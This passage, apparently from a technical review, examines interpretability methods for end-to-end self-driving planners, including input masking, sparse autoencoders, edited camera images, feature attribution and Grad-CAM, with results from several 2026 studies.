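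In a separate experiment in the paper, the researchers masked three inputs: the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reasoning. They also replaced the reasoning with five conflicting versions, including an emergency stop and a left turn, to see whether the paths would spread apart. The table gives the paper's descriptions for the two driving models. In the last two columns, deviation means distance from the recorded human path.

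| Inputs still available | OpenREAD, conflicting reasoning | Alpamayo-1.5, conflicting reasoning | OpenREAD, no reasoning | Alpamayo-1.5, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision and recent motion | No effect | No effect | Some deviation | No deviation |
| Vision | No effect | No effect | Some deviation | Some deviation |
| Recent motion | Some effect | No effect | Large deviation | Large deviation |
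| Neither | Good effect | No effect | Large deviation, unusable path | Large deviation, unusable path |

Removing vision harmed OpenREAD and Alpamayo-1.5 more than removing the motion history. OpenREAD followed the written reasoning only when it had no images, and Alpamayo-1.5 never followed it. Two general-purpose models in the same experiment often produced unusable paths when an input was missing, so their results are weak evidence of what they normally rely on.

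These results all come from one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light. The result for Alpamayo-1.5 also conflicts with the 0.64-metre shift in the October study. This may be partly because the plotted paths in the masking experiment were compared by eye, and a shift of that size is easy to miss on a path tens of metres long. The October figure is better evidence because it is an average over many scenes and three seeds. Even so, both results suggest that the written reasoning influences Alpamayo-1.5's path much less than the cameras do.

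### Rewriting activations as separable features

Repainting shows that an object affects the path, but not how the network produces that effect. The network's activations are hard to interpret directly because a single activation may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable thing, such as a red light.

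With $x$ for the activations, $z$ for the features and $k$ for the number of features allowed to be active, a common version computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}x,\,k)\big),\qquad \hat{x}=W_{\text{dec}}z .$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts the two weight matrices so that the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ match $x$ as closely as possible. Researchers test a feature by changing its value in $z$, rebuilding the activations and running the rest of the planner on them.

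A description with few active features isn't always correct. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the autoencoder has learned the directions (1, 0) for a red light, (0, 1) for a pedestrian and (0.6, 0.8) for a car ahead. If a red light and a pedestrian together produce the activations (3, 4), an autoencoder that allows only one active feature will represent them as a car ahead with strength 5. This reconstructs the activations exactly, since 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), but wrongly replaces the red light and the pedestrian with a car.

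### Comparing edited images with altered features

*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to one planner. The planner receives a front-camera image, four seconds of the car's own motion and a route command, and combines them into 384 numbers. From these it generates 50 candidate paths and selects the one with the lowest predicted error. An autoencoder rewrites the 384 numbers as 384 features, with at most 24 active at a time.

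To find out what the features represented, the researchers sorted those that tended to be active in the same scenes into four groups: slow straight driving, fast straight driving, left turns and right turns. They could identify the route command from these groups with 98.3% accuracy, though this is less impressive given that the command is one of the planner's inputs.

The researchers then ran 9,000 images through the network with every combination of three route commands and two motion histories. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The remaining two thirds came from the command and the motion history. These shares are for the features, not the path, and they depend on the two histories chosen, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 metres per second.

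For the image edits, a language model proposed one change per scene and an image generator made it. This produced 615 edited images from 1,000 scenes, including 193 in which a green light became red and 145 with an added pedestrian. In one example, turning the light red changed the planned path from driving on to a full stop. The researchers also raised the activation of individual features, testing each in the 64 scenes where it was most active. Raising the feature with the best-controlled effect on braking increased braking in every scene tested.

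If a feature links red lights to braking, it should respond when an edit turns the light red, and raising it directly should make the car brake. Gagvani and colleagues checked this for the features that responded most to edits that should stop the car. The directions of the two effects matched in 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. The correlation was 0.172, so a feature's response to the edit explained only about 3% of the variation in its effect on braking. The researchers emphasise that the relationship was positive for all three kinds of edit, but it is too weak to predict a particular feature's effect on braking from its response to an image.

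The weak agreement may arise because a feature can detect a red light without contributing to the braking, but there are other possible reasons. Editing the image changes many features together, while the other test raises one at a time. The two tests also use different scenes. A red-light feature may be most active when the car has already stopped, and raising it there can't produce much more braking.

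Some edits were plainly faulty, such as one in which the generator put a stop sign in an odd place and deleted parked cars. The paper also lists as a failure an edit that added a clear stop sign but barely shortened the path. That may instead be an important failure of the planner. The comparison uses only "successful" edits, a term the paper doesn't define. If the researchers discarded edits because the planner didn't react, the true agreement would be weaker still.

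### Which features affect a path's score

In *Driving the Wrong Way* (July 2026), Motzkus and Bernhard applied sparse autoencoders to GTRS and iPad, two planners that score candidate paths and choose the best one. They argue that saliency maps are of limited use in driving because several factors influence each decision, while the maps "highlight only the most prominent aspect".

Taken literally, this claim is too strong, since a Grad-CAM map can highlight a traffic light and a pedestrian at once. But the map adds up all the influences at each location, so opposing ones can cancel. Motzkus and Bernhard state the argument without testing it, but their method avoids the problem by making a separate map for each feature.

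For each feature, they look at the scenes where it is most active and at a heatmap of the pixels that contribute to its activation. They warn that these heatmaps can also be misleading. A feature may represent the weather or the car's speed, neither of which has a location in the image. In GTRS, the convolutional layers also tend to make the heatmap highlight the centre of the image, whatever the feature represents.

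The method shows whether an active feature supports the chosen path or counts against it. In one scene, a feature for yellow markings at left turns was highly active but counted against the path GTRS chose, which went straight. Someone who saw only the activations could have concluded that the markings were a reason for choosing that path.

To estimate which features affect a score $f$, Motzkus and Bernhard multiply each feature's gradient by its distance from its average value $\bar z_i$:

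$$\alpha_i=\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i-\bar z_i).$$

The second step is to replace the most promising features with their average values, one at a time, and measure how much the score actually changes. This catches features whose effect the gradient overestimates. A feature with a gradient of zero, as can happen when two lane markings are redundant, may never be tested this way.

In the analysis, features for a car ahead affected GTRS's score for obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard interpret this as a learned correlation, because cars often queue at lights. That is plausible, but a stopped car ahead also physically prevents the planner's car from running the light, so some of the effect may not be a shortcut. Replacing the car with empty road while keeping the red light would help separate the two explanations.

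Finally, they zeroed out three features that seemed to harm several scores. The table shows the effect on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded drives. Higher is better on every measure.

| Measure | Features unchanged | Three features set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Avoiding at-fault collisions | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
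| Obeying traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The altered version also beat the original planner without the autoencoder, which scored 0.524. This is good evidence that the three features together influence which path GTRS chooses. It doesn't show what they represent, because Motzkus and Bernhard selected them for their effect on the scores. Setting random groups of three features to zero would show whether the gain was specific to these three or whether many changes make the planner more cautious.

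The autoencoder can also change the behaviour it is used to explain. Its rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of 0.9975 with the originals, yet inserting the autoencoder lowered the overall score from 0.524 to 0.497. Another version, with a similarity of 0.9904, lowered it to 0.418. An explanation of the rebuilt activations may therefore leave out something small that matters to the driving.

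The two autoencoder studies and the image-editing studies were open loop, so a small change in a planned path might grow or disappear once the car was driving.

### Grad-CAM on the same planner

No published study seems to compare Grad-CAM with the results of repainting images or altering features on the same planner. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared attention with object removal, but they left out methods that need gradients because they wanted measures fast enough to use while driving. Motzkus and Bernhard report one case where gradients and removal agree. In the driving network iPad, the rear camera had no measurable gradient, and removing its image didn't change the features. This is some evidence that gradients can show whether a network relies on an entire camera, but it doesn't show whether a gradient map can rank objects within an image.

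The planner of Gagvani and colleagues would suit such a comparison because its convolutional part works on a 32 × 32 grid, fine enough for a useful Grad-CAM map, and edited images already exist for it. An engineer could sum the raw Grad-CAM values over each traffic light, change the light's colour and record how far the path moves. The lights with low values would be the most informative. If changing the colour of one moved the path a long way, that would show the risk of ruling out a region because its Grad-CAM values are low.
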